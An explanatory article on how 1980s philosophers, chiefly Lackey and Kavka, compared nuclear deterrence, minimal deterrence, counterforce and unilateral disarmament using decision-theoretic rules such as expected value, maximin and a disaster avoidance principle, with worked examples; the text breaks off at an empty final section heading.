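# Comparing nuclear policies by their consequences when the probability of war is unknown

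## How nuclear policies are compared by their consequences

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads for this purpose, and in the early 1980s philosophers in the United States and Britain began to ask in earnest whether the practice was justified. Some of them listed the policies open to a government and the disasters each might lead to, judged how bad and how likely each disaster was, and calculated which policy was best. This method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The philosophers who used it reached opposite conclusions, largely because it required probabilities that nobody had measured.

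### The four policies

The economist Jacob Viner applied the word "deterrent" to the atomic bomb as early as 1945, according to The New York Review of Books. He thought that if two atomic powers can each retaliate in kind, each can deter the other from using atomic weapons. In *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) describes a problem with such threats. Suppose a government threatens to punish the enemy by doing Y if he does X. Once the enemy has done X, the government may have no good reason left to do Y, and the enemy may be holding a further threat in reserve in case it does. An enemy who sees this may not believe the government's threat. Lewis calls this the credibility problem, and nuclear policies differ largely in how they deal with it.

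**Deterrence**, without qualification, here means the superpowers' practice in the 1980s. They aimed large arsenals at military forces as well as cities, and NATO also planned to use battlefield nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion.

**Minimal deterrence** means keeping only the smallest arsenal that could still retaliate after an attack. Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, adds that it would aim to deter a nuclear attack "and nothing else". A small force can deter even when the threat to use it is not very credible, because the harm would be so great. If the enemy multiplies the size of the harm by its probability, even a slight chance of losing his cities will deter him. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, relies on the same calculation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes the doctrine as requiring only enough warheads, after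 a surprise first strike, to destroy the attacker's population centres and civilian industry.

**Counterforce** means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. It tries to solve the credibility problem by threatening something that would be worth doing anyway, which is destroying the missiles the enemy might fire next. But Lewis points out that a counterforce arsenal has no natural limit, because the number of weapons a country needs rises with the number the enemy has. American targeting policy is still often called counterforce. *Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks in 2023, explained it as aiming at adversaries' nuclear forces and their command-and-control systems.

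**Unilateral nuclear disarmament** means that one side gives up its nuclear weapons whatever the other does. It keeps its conventional army, and McMahan pairs the policy with a non-nuclear defence. A government can offer mutual disarmament or negotiate for it but cannot adopt it alone, because the other government must also agree. Mutual disarmament is therefore a possible result of one government's options rather than an option itself. Unilateral *steps* fall well short of unilateral disarmament. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny condemned nuclear deterrence as it then stood, but according to Douglas Lackey's *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), his proposals would have scrapped America's land-based and airborne strategic weapons while keeping some of the missile submarines.

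Comparing only four policies is a simplification. In *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985), Henry Shue sorts nuclear strategies by their targets and timing, and grants that strategists have worked out far more than four; counterforce alone could be split by whether it targets missiles, troop concentrations or the chain of command. Each extra policy needs its own estimates, which is one reason the philosophers kept the list short.

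### Why the question came up around 1980

For much of the 1970s the superpowers pursued détente, a deliberate easing of tension, but it was over by the end of the decade. Looking back, Lackey points to two events. In 1979 the Soviet Union sent troops beyond its borders for the first time since 1968, and in 1980 the Americans elected Ronald Reagan, who publicly denounced the Soviets as a focus of evil. Reagan's Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, spoke in 1981 of firing nuclear "shots across the bow", and his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, spoke in 1982 of "prevailing" in a nuclear conflict. In June 1982, 700,000 people demonstrated for peace in New York's Central Park. In England, according to *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?*, some 70,000 protesters formed a 14-mile chain on 1 April 1983, starting from the air base at Greenham Common, where American cruise missiles were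 due to arrive.

On Lackey's account, Reagan's rearmament was less of a break with earlier policy than the crowds might suggest. Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, but Jimmy Carter had already decided to put new missiles in Europe, and Reagan's directives for the strategic forces differed little from one Carter had issued in 1980. Even the remarks by Haig and Weinberger reflected long-standing policy, but the public took them seriously because tensions had risen. Moral writing soon followed. The Virginia Quarterly Review traced the revival of ethical concern to Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) and the American Catholic bishops' 1983 pastoral letter on deterrence.

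The philosophers also took up an older debate about whether it was better to be "red" (to live under Soviet domination) or dead. McMahan thinks either answer is a poor basis for policy. As a personal preference, it reflects only whether the speaker would find life under Soviet rule worth living. Even as a judgement about a whole country, it leaves out neutral countries, the enemy's own people and everyone yet to be born. Moreover, every available policy carries some chance of war and some chance of domination, so the practical question is how much more of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

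### Only outcomes and their chances count

An argument of this kind is consequentialist, meaning that it judges a policy only by how good or bad its possible outcomes are and how likely they are. Much of the moral writing of the time did not argue from outcomes. Kenny held that deterrence is wrong because everyone in the chain of command must be willing to massacre millions of non-combatants if ordered to. That objection applies however unlikely the order is. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka named the underlying idea the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to form an intention to do what one knows to be wrong.

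Lackey's review illustrates the difference between the two approaches with an example. A nation faces a 90 per cent chance of nuclear attack and can cut this to 10 per cent only by building a Retaliation Machine that is sure to strike back. The nation will never strike first, and if the machine does go off, total deaths will not be much greater than the attack alone would have caused. Building the machine therefore cuts expected deaths to roughly a ninth of what they were, which for a consequentialist nearly settles the question. A critic who thinks like Kenny will still ask what the builders have made themselves willing to do. Lackey calls the first outlook "world-centred" and the second "agent-centred", and admits that he is far from able to refute the second.

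Intentions and threats matter in a consequentialist comparison because they have effects. Kavka points out that an intention to retaliate can change an enemy's behaviour even if nobody ever acts on it, and he calls such effects "autonomous effects". A consequentialist counts them in full, along with the risk that someone will one day carry out the threat, but gives no weight to objections that don't depend on the threat's effects.

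### A small example

The standard tool for such comparisons is the decision matrix, a table with the policies as rows, the possible states of the world as columns and the outcomes in the cells. The numbers in the matrix below are invented. Zero stands for peace, and lower scores mean worse outcomes. Exactly one of the three columns describes the actual world, but the government does not know which.

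| Policy | Calm: the rival has no designs and nothing goes wrong | Ambition: the rival would subdue any country unable to retaliate | Mishap: a false alarm leads to war if both sides have nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | 0 (peace) | 0 (peace) | −100 (two-sided nuclear war) |
| Deterrence plus a useless bomber | −1 | −1 | −101 |
| Unilateral nuclear disarmament | 0 (peace) | −20 (domination) | 0 (peace) |

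Dominance is the least controversial rule. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Plain deterrence dominates deterrence with the bomber, because the bomber lowers the value by one unit in every column and has no other effect. Dominance therefore rules out the bomber without any discussion of probabilities. It doesn't rank deterrence against disarmament, because deterrence does better under Ambition and disarmament does better under Mishap.

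Expected value gives an answer if someone supplies probabilities. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the probabilities are 20 per cent for Ambition, 2 per cent for Mishap and 78 per cent for Calm. The expected value of deterrence is 0.02 × −100 = −2, and that of disarmament is 0.20 × −20 = −4, so deterrence ranks higher. If Mishap rises to 6 per cent and Calm falls to 74 per cent, deterrence drops to −6 while disarmament stays at −4, so disarmament ranks higher. With Ambition at 20 per cent, the two policies have equal expected value when the probability of Mishap is 4 per cent.

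The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −100 under deterrence and −20 under disarmament, so maximin favours disarmament.

| Policy | Expected value, Mishap at 2% | Expected value, Mishap at 6% | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | −2 | −6 | −100 |
| Deterrence plus a useless bomber | −3 | −7 | −101 |
| Unilateral nuclear disarmament | −4 | −4 | −20 |

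The last column is the same whether the probability of war is 2 per cent, 6 per cent or one in a million. This is useful when the probability is unknown, but it means the column ignores the probability even when it is known. Lackey makes a similar objection to Kenny, who argued that the aftermath of nuclear war is an evil out of proportion to any political goal. Defenders of deterrence say that its whole function is to prevent nuclear war. If so, Lackey replies, the policies should be compared by their chances of success rather than by their worst outcomes.

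Dominance reasoning is safe only when the choice of policy does not change the probabilities of the columns. For example, disarmament looks better in both columns if they are labelled "the rival attacks" and "the rival does not attack". If the rival attacks, a one-sided nuclear attack will probably kill fewer people in total than a two-sided war. If the rival does not attack, the disarmed country has saved the money it would have spent on weapons. But disarming might itself make an attack more likely. The first matrix avoids this problem by stipulating that its columns describe ambitions and faulty warning systems that exist whichever policy the government picks.

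The usual defence of expected value is that choosing by it gives good results in the long run. Sven Ove Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) gives the example of a region that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. Chance variations largely average out over so many accidents, so making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. Hansson includes nuclear war among the effects too extreme to average out, however many other decisions people make by the same rule. Using expected value to compare nuclear policies therefore requires a different justification.

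### What anyone knows about the probabilities

Which of these rules a government can use depends on what it knows. Following the economist Frank Knight (1921), decision theorists speak of decisions under "risk" when the probabilities are known. Hansson uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and "ignorance" for none, though other writers use "uncertainty" for the last case. Fully known probabilities are rare. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, strictly speaking, the only clear-cut cases seem to be idealised ones with fair dice and coins.

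A government can sometimes choose between the two policies without knowing the exact probabilities. In the matrix above, two-sided war is five times as bad as domination, so deterrence comes out ahead only if Ambition is more than five times as probable as Mishap. A government that was sure only that Ambition had a probability of at least 20 per cent and Mishap at most 3 per cent could therefore choose deterrence. A rough ranking, which shows only that Ambition is more probable than Mishap and not by how much, would not be enough to decide.

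Maximin can be used without any probabilities. Apparently, so can the Laplace criterion, which a McGraw Hill textbook glossary defines as giving every event the same probability and choosing the option with the highest expected value. At one third for each column, deterrence scores about −33 and disarmament about −7. But the result depends on how the possibilities are divided into columns. Splitting Ambition into six ways the rival might try to subdue a disarmed country makes eight columns. At one eighth each, deterrence scores −12.5 and disarmament −15, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has learned anything new about the Soviet Union.

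The real comparison is also harder than the example because nuclear policies are meant to change what the rival does, so each policy needs its own set of probabilities, such as the chance of two-sided war under deterrence, the chance of a one-sided attack or of domination after disarmament, and so on for minimal deterrence and counterforce. A few of these are easy to assign, since there can be no two-sided nuclear war while one side has no nuclear weapons. There was very little evidence for most of the others. Two nuclear-armed superpowers had faced each other only since 1949, and neither had ever disarmed or cut its arsenal to the minimum.

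McMahan notes that a case for disarmament doesn't strictly require knowing the absolute probability of war under deterrence. It is enough that disarming would lower that probability without raising the probability of domination by significantly more. But the absolute probability still matters. If war under deterrence is already very unlikely, disarmament can lower its probability only slightly, while the probability of domination, which McMahan concedes is low under deterrence, could rise much more.

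Defenders of deterrence claimed that the chance of nuclear war was quite small with the deterrent and that a Soviet attack was nearly certain without it. Kenny replied that nobody knows the probabilities. Lackey thought it better to argue at length that the estimates were false, and he endorsed unilateral disarmament partly because of what James Sterba describes as a comparison of expected consequences. Kavka, who devised a rule for cases where only rough rankings can be trusted, favored deterrence.

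## The casualty comparison that favoured unilateral disarmament

Lackey argued for disarmament in "Missiles and Morals", published in the summer of 1982. He argued as a utilitarian, a consequentialist who counts everyone equally, so a Russian death mattered as much as an American one. In his review of Kenny, he later judged that most American philosophers writing on deterrence had followed Kavka in thinking that the benefits of an immoral intention can outweigh its wrongness. Anyone who defends deterrence this way has to be sure that the benefits are real, and Lackey argued that, on balance, they were not.

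Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, summarises the argument, which compares the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence with the most likely kind if the United States alone gave up its nuclear weapons. The war under deterrence would be two-sided, and he claimed that it would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack on a disarmed America. If lives lost or saved are the main measure of a nuclear policy, deterrence is better only if nuclear war would be more than fifteen times as likely under disarmament. Lackey didn't believe the difference was that large, and he concluded that deterrence "in its present form" should be condemned on utilitarian grounds.

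This argument depends only on the ratio between the chances of nuclear war under the two policies, so a reader can follow it without knowing either chance. The words "at least" help Lackey, because if the true factor is thirty, deterrence has to reduce the chance of war thirtyfold. But the last step is a belief about the ratio, and someone who thinks that deterrence makes war a hundred times less likely can accept everything else and still favour deterrence.

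Lackey also answers the objection that expected value makes sense only over a long run of cases. He imagines a hundred people held by a sadistic dictator, who may either draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw a number from 0 to 99 and execute all hundred if it is 54. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one and each prisoner has a 1 per cent chance of dying, so a prisoner has little reason to prefer one method to the other. More generally, expected deaths divided by the number of people at risk gives the average person's chance of being killed. Someone who wants that chance to be as low as possible has a reason to minimise expected deaths even if the lottery is held only once. People who still think it worse to lose a whole group at once than to lose the same number of people separately should count a two-sided war as more than fifteen times as bad, which makes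 deterrence harder to defend.

### Working the arithmetic

Suppose a one-sided attack would kill N people and a two-sided war would kill 15N. Let p be the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence and q the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament. Ignoring other outcomes, expected deaths are 15pN under deterrence and qN under disarmament. N cancels, so deterrence has fewer expected deaths only if q is greater than 15p.

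If p is 2 per cent, the break-even point for q is 30 per cent. Disarmament could therefore raise the chance of nuclear attack from 2 to 20 per cent and still produce fewer expected casualties than deterrence. If the chance of attack after disarmament were 40 per cent, deterrence would produce fewer. If p is 7 per cent, the break-even point is fifteen times that, or 105 per cent. No probability can exceed 100 per cent, so disarmament produces fewer expected casualties even if the Soviet Union is certain to attack a disarmed America. The same is true whenever p is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent.

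The next table gives the break-even points for other casualty factors. Each of the three middle columns shows the chance of a one-sided attack above which deterrence would have fewer expected deaths.

| Deaths in a two-sided war, as a multiple of deaths in a one-sided attack | Chance of war under deterrence: 1% | 2% | 5% | Deterrence cannot win if its own chance of war is at or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
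| 2 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 15 | 15% | 30% | 75% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | never | 3.3% |
| 50 | 50% | never | never | 2% |

The two chances have to cover the same period, and its length can change which policy has fewer expected deaths. Suppose, as an invented case, that deterrence carries a 0.5 per cent chance of two-sided war each year, disarmament carries a 10 per cent chance of one-sided attack each year, and at most one nuclear war ever happens. If a two-sided war kills fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack, deterrence has fewer expected deaths over one year, because fifteen times 0.5 is 7.5, which is less than 10. Over thirty years the chance of two-sided war grows to about 14 per cent and the chance of a one-sided attack to about 96 per cent. Fifteen times 14 is 210, so disarmament now has fewer than half the expected deaths. The ranking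 changes between the seventh year and the eighth because the chance of a one-sided attack grows more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent, while the chance of two-sided war keeps rising almost steadily.

A government that expects to choose again in a few years can reasonably use the short period. But Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), thought nuclear disarmament was unlikely except over a relatively long time, and wanted a deterrent that would not fail even once in that time. Over fifty years, the chance of war under deterrence stays below the one-in-fifteen limit only if the annual chance averages less than about 0.14 per cent, or roughly one in 700.

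Lackey thought that the annual chance could not be negligible, and he used road deaths to make the point. If a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, killed 200 million people outside the United States, and drivers killed 20,000 people a year inside it, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey asks whether anyone could honestly believe that superpower deterrence would last longer than that without a catastrophe, given how nations have swung between rationality and irrationality. A reader who shares his reaction will rule out an annual chance of one in 10,000, but the comparison with driving does not narrow the wide range between one in 10,000 and one in 700.

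### The same figures under other rules

A government could apply rules other than expected value to these figures. Maximin favours disarmament, since N deaths are fewer than 15N, and would even if a two-sided war killed only slightly more people than a one-sided attack. The government can't use dominance to choose between the policies, because its choice may change the chance of war.

Under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, a government that can trust only rough rankings should minimise the total probability of disaster. Which policy does this depends on what counts as a disaster. If a one-sided nuclear attack counts, the factor of fifteen doesn't matter, because the principle takes no account of how large each disaster is. Deterrence is then the better choice if it reduces the probability of nuclear war by any amount. If only two-sided war counts, disarmament is the better choice, because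 a disarmed country can't take part in one.

Suppose a nuclear attack would be five times as likely after disarmament as nuclear war was under deterrence. Lackey's arithmetic then favours disarmament by three to one, but Kavka's principle favours deterrence if both kinds of war count as disasters. So two people can agree on every probability and casualty figure and still disagree about the policy.

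### What the factor of fifteen assumes

If a two-sided war killed equal numbers of Americans and Soviets and nobody else, Lackey's factor of fifteen would mean that it killed 7.5 times as many Americans as a one-sided attack. His figure therefore makes most sense if the Soviets would attack a disarmed country with far fewer weapons, or aim them at different targets. That is plausible, because a disarmed America would have no missile silos to destroy, and an attacker who wanted it to surrender would have no reason to destroy most of it first. But if the Soviets would launch the same attack in both cases, the factor falls to two. With a 2 per cent chance of war under deterrence, the break-even chance of a one-sided attack then falls from 30 per cent to 4 per cent.

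Deaths in other countries raise the factor. Lackey counts five nations practising deterrence in 1985, with about a third of the world's population. Everyone else would be exposed to the fallout and climatic effects of a war their governments had not prepared to fight. Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war would kill 150 million in the two superpowers. Adding Lackey's figure of 200 million deaths from nuclear winter to the toll of the two-sided war would raise the factor from 15 to 35, provided the smaller attack did not also cause a nuclear winter.

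The phrase "most likely sort" raises another difficulty. Expected value depends on the average number of deaths across all possible wars, and the most likely war may not kill the average number. American plans allowed for wars that stopped early, and Lackey himself mentions a policy of "strategic withhold", which exempted enemy population centres from attack at least in the opening stages. If half of all wars under deterrence killed N people and the other half killed 15N, the average would be 8N, and with p at 2 per cent the break-even point would fall to 16 per cent. Lackey had reason to doubt that many wars would end so soon. He agreed with Kenny that using battlefield nuclear weapons would make the use of larger ones more likely, and he thought the Pershing II missiles in Europe made that step easier still. The same adjustment applies to disarmament, since a one-sided attack could also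 be much larger than the most likely one.

The factor would also be lower if the defender could retaliate with restraint. Under a policy Kavka calls Scrupulous Retaliation, a nation answers an attack only with limited strikes on military and economic targets far from cities. If this cut deaths in a two-sided war to a third, Lackey's factor would fall from fifteen to five. But the policy would reduce expected deaths only if war did not become three times as likely, and Kavka says that nobody really knows whether a milder threat deters less well. He also doubts that retaliation in an actual war would be as restrained as planned. An adversary who knew about the policy might even move his most valuable targets into cities, where the defender would be unwilling to hit them.

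In Lackey's example of the Retaliation Machine, building the machine saves lives only because he stipulated that the same factor was close to one. With a factor of fifteen, cutting the chance of attack from 90 to 10 per cent would raise expected deaths from 0.9N to 1.5N. Lackey thought that actual retaliation would multiply the dead, so he could see the appeal of the machine and still reject the deterrence that existed.

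A utilitarian total also does not show who bears the risk. The table below uses invented probabilities and death tolls, again with a factor of fifteen and equal losses on both sides in a two-sided war.

| | Deterrence | Unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of nuclear war | 2% (two-sided) | 20% (one-sided) |
| Deaths if it happens | 75 million Americans and 75 million Soviets | 10 million Americans |
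| Expected American deaths | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 1.5 million | 0 |
| Expected deaths in total | 3 million | 2 million |

Disarmament has the lower total, as Lackey's argument predicts, but it leaves Americans worse off. Using Lackey's figure of 234 million for the American population, the average American's chance of being killed rises from about 0.64 to 0.85 per cent, while the average Soviet citizen's chance falls from about 0.55 per cent to zero. The dictator's lottery was different because every prisoner ran the same risk under both options, so nobody lost by the choice.

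A government that cared only about its own citizens would use a factor of 7.5 in this case and would choose deterrence as soon as the chance of a one-sided attack exceeded 15 per cent. In the philosopher David Gauthier's account, a threatened nation has to ask how much deterrence improves its prospect of avoiding attack, and how much worse it would be to retaliate than to acquiesce. Most governments, unlike Lackey's utilitarian, do not count the other side's dead in full when they answer these questions.

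### The 1983 exchange

A year after publishing "Missiles and Morals", *Philosophy & Public Affairs* carried two criticisms of it, Kavka's "Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament" and Russell Hardin's "Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament". Lackey (1983) replied to both in the five-page *Disarmament Revisited*. Kavka and Lackey developed their positions further in later books and articles. The most important objections concern the chance of a one-sided attack, the outcomes that a count of lives omits, and policies other than deterrence and disarmament.

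#### How likely is an attack on a disarmed country?

This objection concerns a probability. Suppose defenders of deterrence were right that a Soviet attack was nearly certain without it. If the chance of war was 95 per cent without the deterrent and 2 per cent with it, war was more than 47 times as likely without it. That ratio easily outweighs the casualty factor, so deterrence passes Lackey's test. This helps to explain why Lackey disputed such estimates.

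Lackey says, in making a different point, that the United States contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954 and against China in 1964. The United States did not attack in 1948, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to reply. A nuclear power can therefore refrain from attacking a rival that has no nuclear weapons, which counts against treating an attack as nearly certain. But Lackey also says that the main reasons for holding back in all three cases were military rather than moral. Military reasons change as arsenals grow, and Soviet leaders in the 1980s had far more weapons to use against a disarmed America than American leaders had in 1948.

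Kavka thought that the nuclear adversaries of his day were strongly disposed to err on the side of caution, which would make them easy to deter. Their caution is weaker evidence of how they would treat a country that could not retaliate, because it came partly from the prospect of retaliation. Kavka was more worried about future leaders who might be willing to take great risks. The Western democracies had taken a long time to recognise the threat from Hitler, and he feared that they might be just as slow to strengthen a weak deterrent. Lackey also expected nations to behave irrationally occasionally, which he took as a reason to think deterrence would eventually fail. Both can be right, because a reckless Soviet leader would make two-sided war more likely under deterrence and a one-sided attack more likely after disarmament. The ranking of the two policies depends on which chance rises more.

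McMahan offers a crude generalisation about how people arrive at their estimates. Opponents of nuclear weapons tend to fear nuclear war more than they fear the Soviets, while supporters fear the Soviets more. Opponents therefore often describe the effects of a nuclear war and play down the Soviet threat. Lackey's argument fits this pattern, since it combines a high casualty factor with a modest estimate of the chance of attack. This is not evidence that either is wrong, but readers who fear the Soviets more than war are unlikely to accept his estimate of the chance of attack.

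#### Blackmail and other outcomes missing from the count

A rival with a nuclear monopoly might get what it wants by threatening an attack without launching one. Kavka lists nuclear blackmail leading to world domination, alongside nuclear attack, among the dangers that lead a superpower to rely on deterrence. Such blackmail might kill nobody, and a comparison of deaths would then leave it out.

Lackey answers that the omission is only in his summary. He considers lives the main consequence to weigh, but says he dealt with blackmail and many other consequences in both "Missiles and Morals" and his book *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons* (1984).

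Treating domination as even moderately bad can change the result. If the chance of war under deterrence stays at 2 per cent, deterrence scores 30 on a scale where a certain one-sided attack scores 100. If disarmament brings a 5 per cent chance of such an attack, it scores 5 for that risk, 25 less than deterrence. But if disarmament also raises the chance of domination by 50 percentage points, the two policies score the same when domination is half as bad as a one-sided nuclear attack. If domination is three times as bad as the attack, and so a fifth as bad as a two-sided war, an increase of just over 8 points is enough. Lackey's result therefore holds only if domination is unlikely or much less bad than many supporters of deterrence believed.

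If a disarmed country gives in to blackmail, its rival has little reason to attack it. So nobody can consistently claim both that a nuclear attack on a disarmed America is nearly certain and that the Soviets would almost certainly dominate it without attacking. A critic who stresses blackmail should lower his estimate of the chance of attack, which makes Lackey's casualty comparison more favourable to disarmament.

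The simple count also omits conventional war. In his review of Kenny, Lackey points out that defending Germany with battlefield nuclear weapons should be compared with defending it with conventional weapons, which would also kill a great many civilians. By the same reasoning, if disarmament made a large conventional war in Europe more likely, his own comparison should include the expected deaths from that war in the total for disarmament.

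American disarmament would also have left Britain, France and China with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could still have fought a two-sided nuclear war with one of them. Kavka deliberately leaves those countries out of his later comparison to simplify it. Lackey argues that the independent British and French forces show that neither country relied on the American deterrent for its security. He says they mostly feared that the superpowers would start a nuclear war over their territory. If he is right, American disarmament might have removed more danger from Western Europe than it added, but the chance of a war between the Soviet Union and the remaining nuclear powers would not have been zero.

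#### The policies missing from the list

Disarmament could be better than the deterrence of the 1980s without being the best policy available. This objection concerns the list of options and does not affect the factor of fifteen. Kavka agreed that the superpowers' actual policies did badly. In his 1987 book he calls minimal deterrence "far superior" to them on utilitarian grounds, and after that he compares only minimal deterrence and unilateral disarmament. He and Lackey therefore both rejected the existing policy but disagreed about what should replace it.

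Lackey had allowed for this possibility by condemning deterrence only in its present form. By 1985 he was also arguing against "finite" deterrence, a more limited kind, on grounds that went beyond utilitarianism. He added that even if that argument failed, extended deterrence, which means threatening nuclear retaliation on behalf of allies, would still need its own justification.

Hardin's title mentions another option, mutual disarmament. If both sides disarmed and kept to the agreement, neither a two-sided war between them nor a one-sided attack by either would be possible, so p and q would no longer matter. But mutual disarmament is hard to achieve. Gauthier says that the dilemma of disarmament has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each superpower would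 most like to be the only one with nuclear weapons and least like to be the only one without them. So each keeps its weapons, even if both would prefer that neither had any.

A government can keep its deterrent while it negotiates. Suppose that the chance of two-sided war under deterrence is 2 per cent and the chance of a one-sided attack after unilateral disarmament is 20 per cent. On the scale used above, deterrence without negotiation scores 30 and unilateral disarmament scores 20, and the lower score is better. If there is a chance s that talks quickly produce an agreement that both sides keep, deterrence with negotiation scores 30 × (1 − s), which is below 20 whenever s is greater than one third. A utilitarian who accepted the factor of fifteen could therefore still oppose unilateral disarmament if he was fairly hopeful about the talks.

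If one side might cheat, talks need a higher chance of success for negotiation to beat unilateral disarmament. Gauthier warns of mistaken unilateral disarmament, in which one side gives up its weapons because it wrongly expects the other to do the same. If half of all agreements ended this way, leaving the honest side with the same 20 per cent risk of attack, talks would need a 50 per cent chance of producing an agreement. If every agreement ended this way, negotiation could never beat unilateral disarmament.

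According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, unilateralists tended to believe that long-standing antagonism and fear made bilateral disarmament impossible, so one side had to make the first reduction alone. They also expected the other side to follow. If it did, unilateral disarmament would lead to mutual disarmament, and q would cover only the dangerous interval before the Soviets gave up their own weapons. If it did not, the United States would face the one-sided risk for as long as the Soviet Union kept its weapons.

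## The case for deterrence as the policy least likely to end in disaster

*Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), which Kavka later revised for his 1987 book, gives a utilitarian argument for deterrence. Kavka published it three years before he criticised Lackey in print. His argument requires only rankings of which disaster is worse and which is more likely, whereas Lackey needed a casualty factor and a view about how much more likely an attack would be after disarmament.

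He describes a superpower deciding whether to practise deterrence against its rival. If it does, it risks nuclear war. If it gives up its nuclear weapons, it risks domination by the rival, which is a lesser disaster but more likely than war would be under deterrence. The 1987 version considers only minimal deterrence, so even a clear win for deterrence there would not justify the superpowers' actual arsenals.

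### Knowing the order but not the amounts

Kavka calls the government's position "two-dimensional uncertainty". The government has no reliable numbers for the two dimensions, which are the probabilities of the outcomes and their utilities (how good or bad they are), but it is confident about the order of each. In the nuclear case, it is sure that war would be worse than domination, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. It therefore knows more than it would under ignorance in Hansson's sense, but much less than it would under risk.

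Kavka thought that neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle a choice of this kind. Expected value depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, but the government trusts only its rankings of these, not exact figures. Suppose the chance of war under deterrence is 5 per cent, the chance of domination after disarmament is 8 per cent, and nothing else can go wrong. If war is 1.2 times as bad as domination, deterrence scores 6 for expected harm and disarmament 8, so deterrence is better. If war is three times as bad, deterrence scores 15 and disarmament still scores 8, so disarmament is better. If the chance of domination is then raised to 20 per cent, disarmament scores 20 and deterrence is better again. All three cases fit the government's rankings. If it used its best guesses for the figures, those guesses would determine which policy came out ahead.

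Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but it ignores the ranking of their probabilities, which is all the government knows about how likely they are. For example, a patient might have an illness that will probably leave her paralysed, and an operation that would cure her but carries a smaller chance of killing her. If she follows maximin and thinks death is worse than paralysis, she must refuse the operation as long as it has any chance of killing her, however small.

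Maximin may not even favour disarmament, because a disarmed country could still suffer a massive nuclear attack. If the government puts every large nuclear war into a single category, the worst possible outcome is the same under deterrence and disarmament, so maximin does not favour either. It favours disarmament only if the government separates one-sided attacks from two-sided wars, as Lackey did, or treats an all-out attack on a disarmed country as impossible.

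### The principle and the test

Kavka's rule for such cases is the disaster avoidance principle. McMahan quotes him as saying that when someone must choose between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". The patient who follows this rule has the operation, because it gives her the best chance of avoiding both death and paralysis. Many people in her position would do the same without being able to quantify anything.

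The principle applies only when every option carries some risk of disaster, since otherwise the chooser could take the safe one. The chooser must also lack reliable numbers but have trustworthy rankings. McMahan reports in a note that Kavka conceded that if nuclear war under deterrence is very likely, avoiding disaster altogether is "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster small matters more. Kavka thought the probability of war was low enough for the principle to apply.

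With two possible disasters, deterrence passes the test if

P(war under deterrence) + P(domination under deterrence) < P(war under disarmament) + P(domination under disarmament).

As in Lackey's comparison, the probabilities have to cover the same period, and a war that ended in domination should count only once. Rearranging the terms makes the test easier to use. Deterrence passes if disarming would raise the probability of domination by more than it would lower the probability of war.

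Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, and he inferred that deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both. He therefore considered deterrence the better policy, even though it was more likely than disarmament to lead to war, the worse of the two disasters.

#### From the better policy to a permissible one

The principle is a rule of rational choice, so Kavka needs a further assumption to reach a moral conclusion. In the opening chapter of his book, he assumes that utilitarian considerations override other moral ones when a great deal is at stake. Where nobody can reliably calculate expected utilities, he counts a great deal as being at stake if some possible outcomes of the available acts differ enormously in value, as they clearly do in nuclear policy. He then narrows the assumption so that even people who believe in absolute prohibitions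 might accept it. It applies only when the stakes are losses rather than gains, people would probably suffer serious injustice if the agent did not perform the most useful act, and that act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

The last restriction requires the risk to be small, whereas the disaster test only compares policies. If deterrence had a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster and disarmament a 45 per cent chance, deterrence would pass the test, but a 40 per cent chance of destroying cities is not a small risk. Kavka's moral argument therefore needs the probability of war under deterrence to be low in absolute terms, as well as lower than the probability of disaster under disarmament. Lackey wanted a government to be nearly certain that its threat would work before it formed the intention to retaliate. Kavka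 replies that the acceptable risk also depends on how grave the deterred offence would be, and that less than near certainty might be enough.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that someone who threatens retaliation must be able to show the people he endangers that the policy benefits them on the whole. Kavka considers this too strict. Quarantine may not benefit the people confined, and private cars may not benefit people who never drive, yet we allow both because the gains to others are large enough. Kavka also thinks a person in a room with dynamite about to explode may throw it out of the window even though it could injure a passerby, and that the case for doing so is stronger if the person's family is in the room. These replies work only if deterrence does more good than harm overall, which the disaster avoidance principle was meant to establish.

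### Two probabilities that the ranking leaves out

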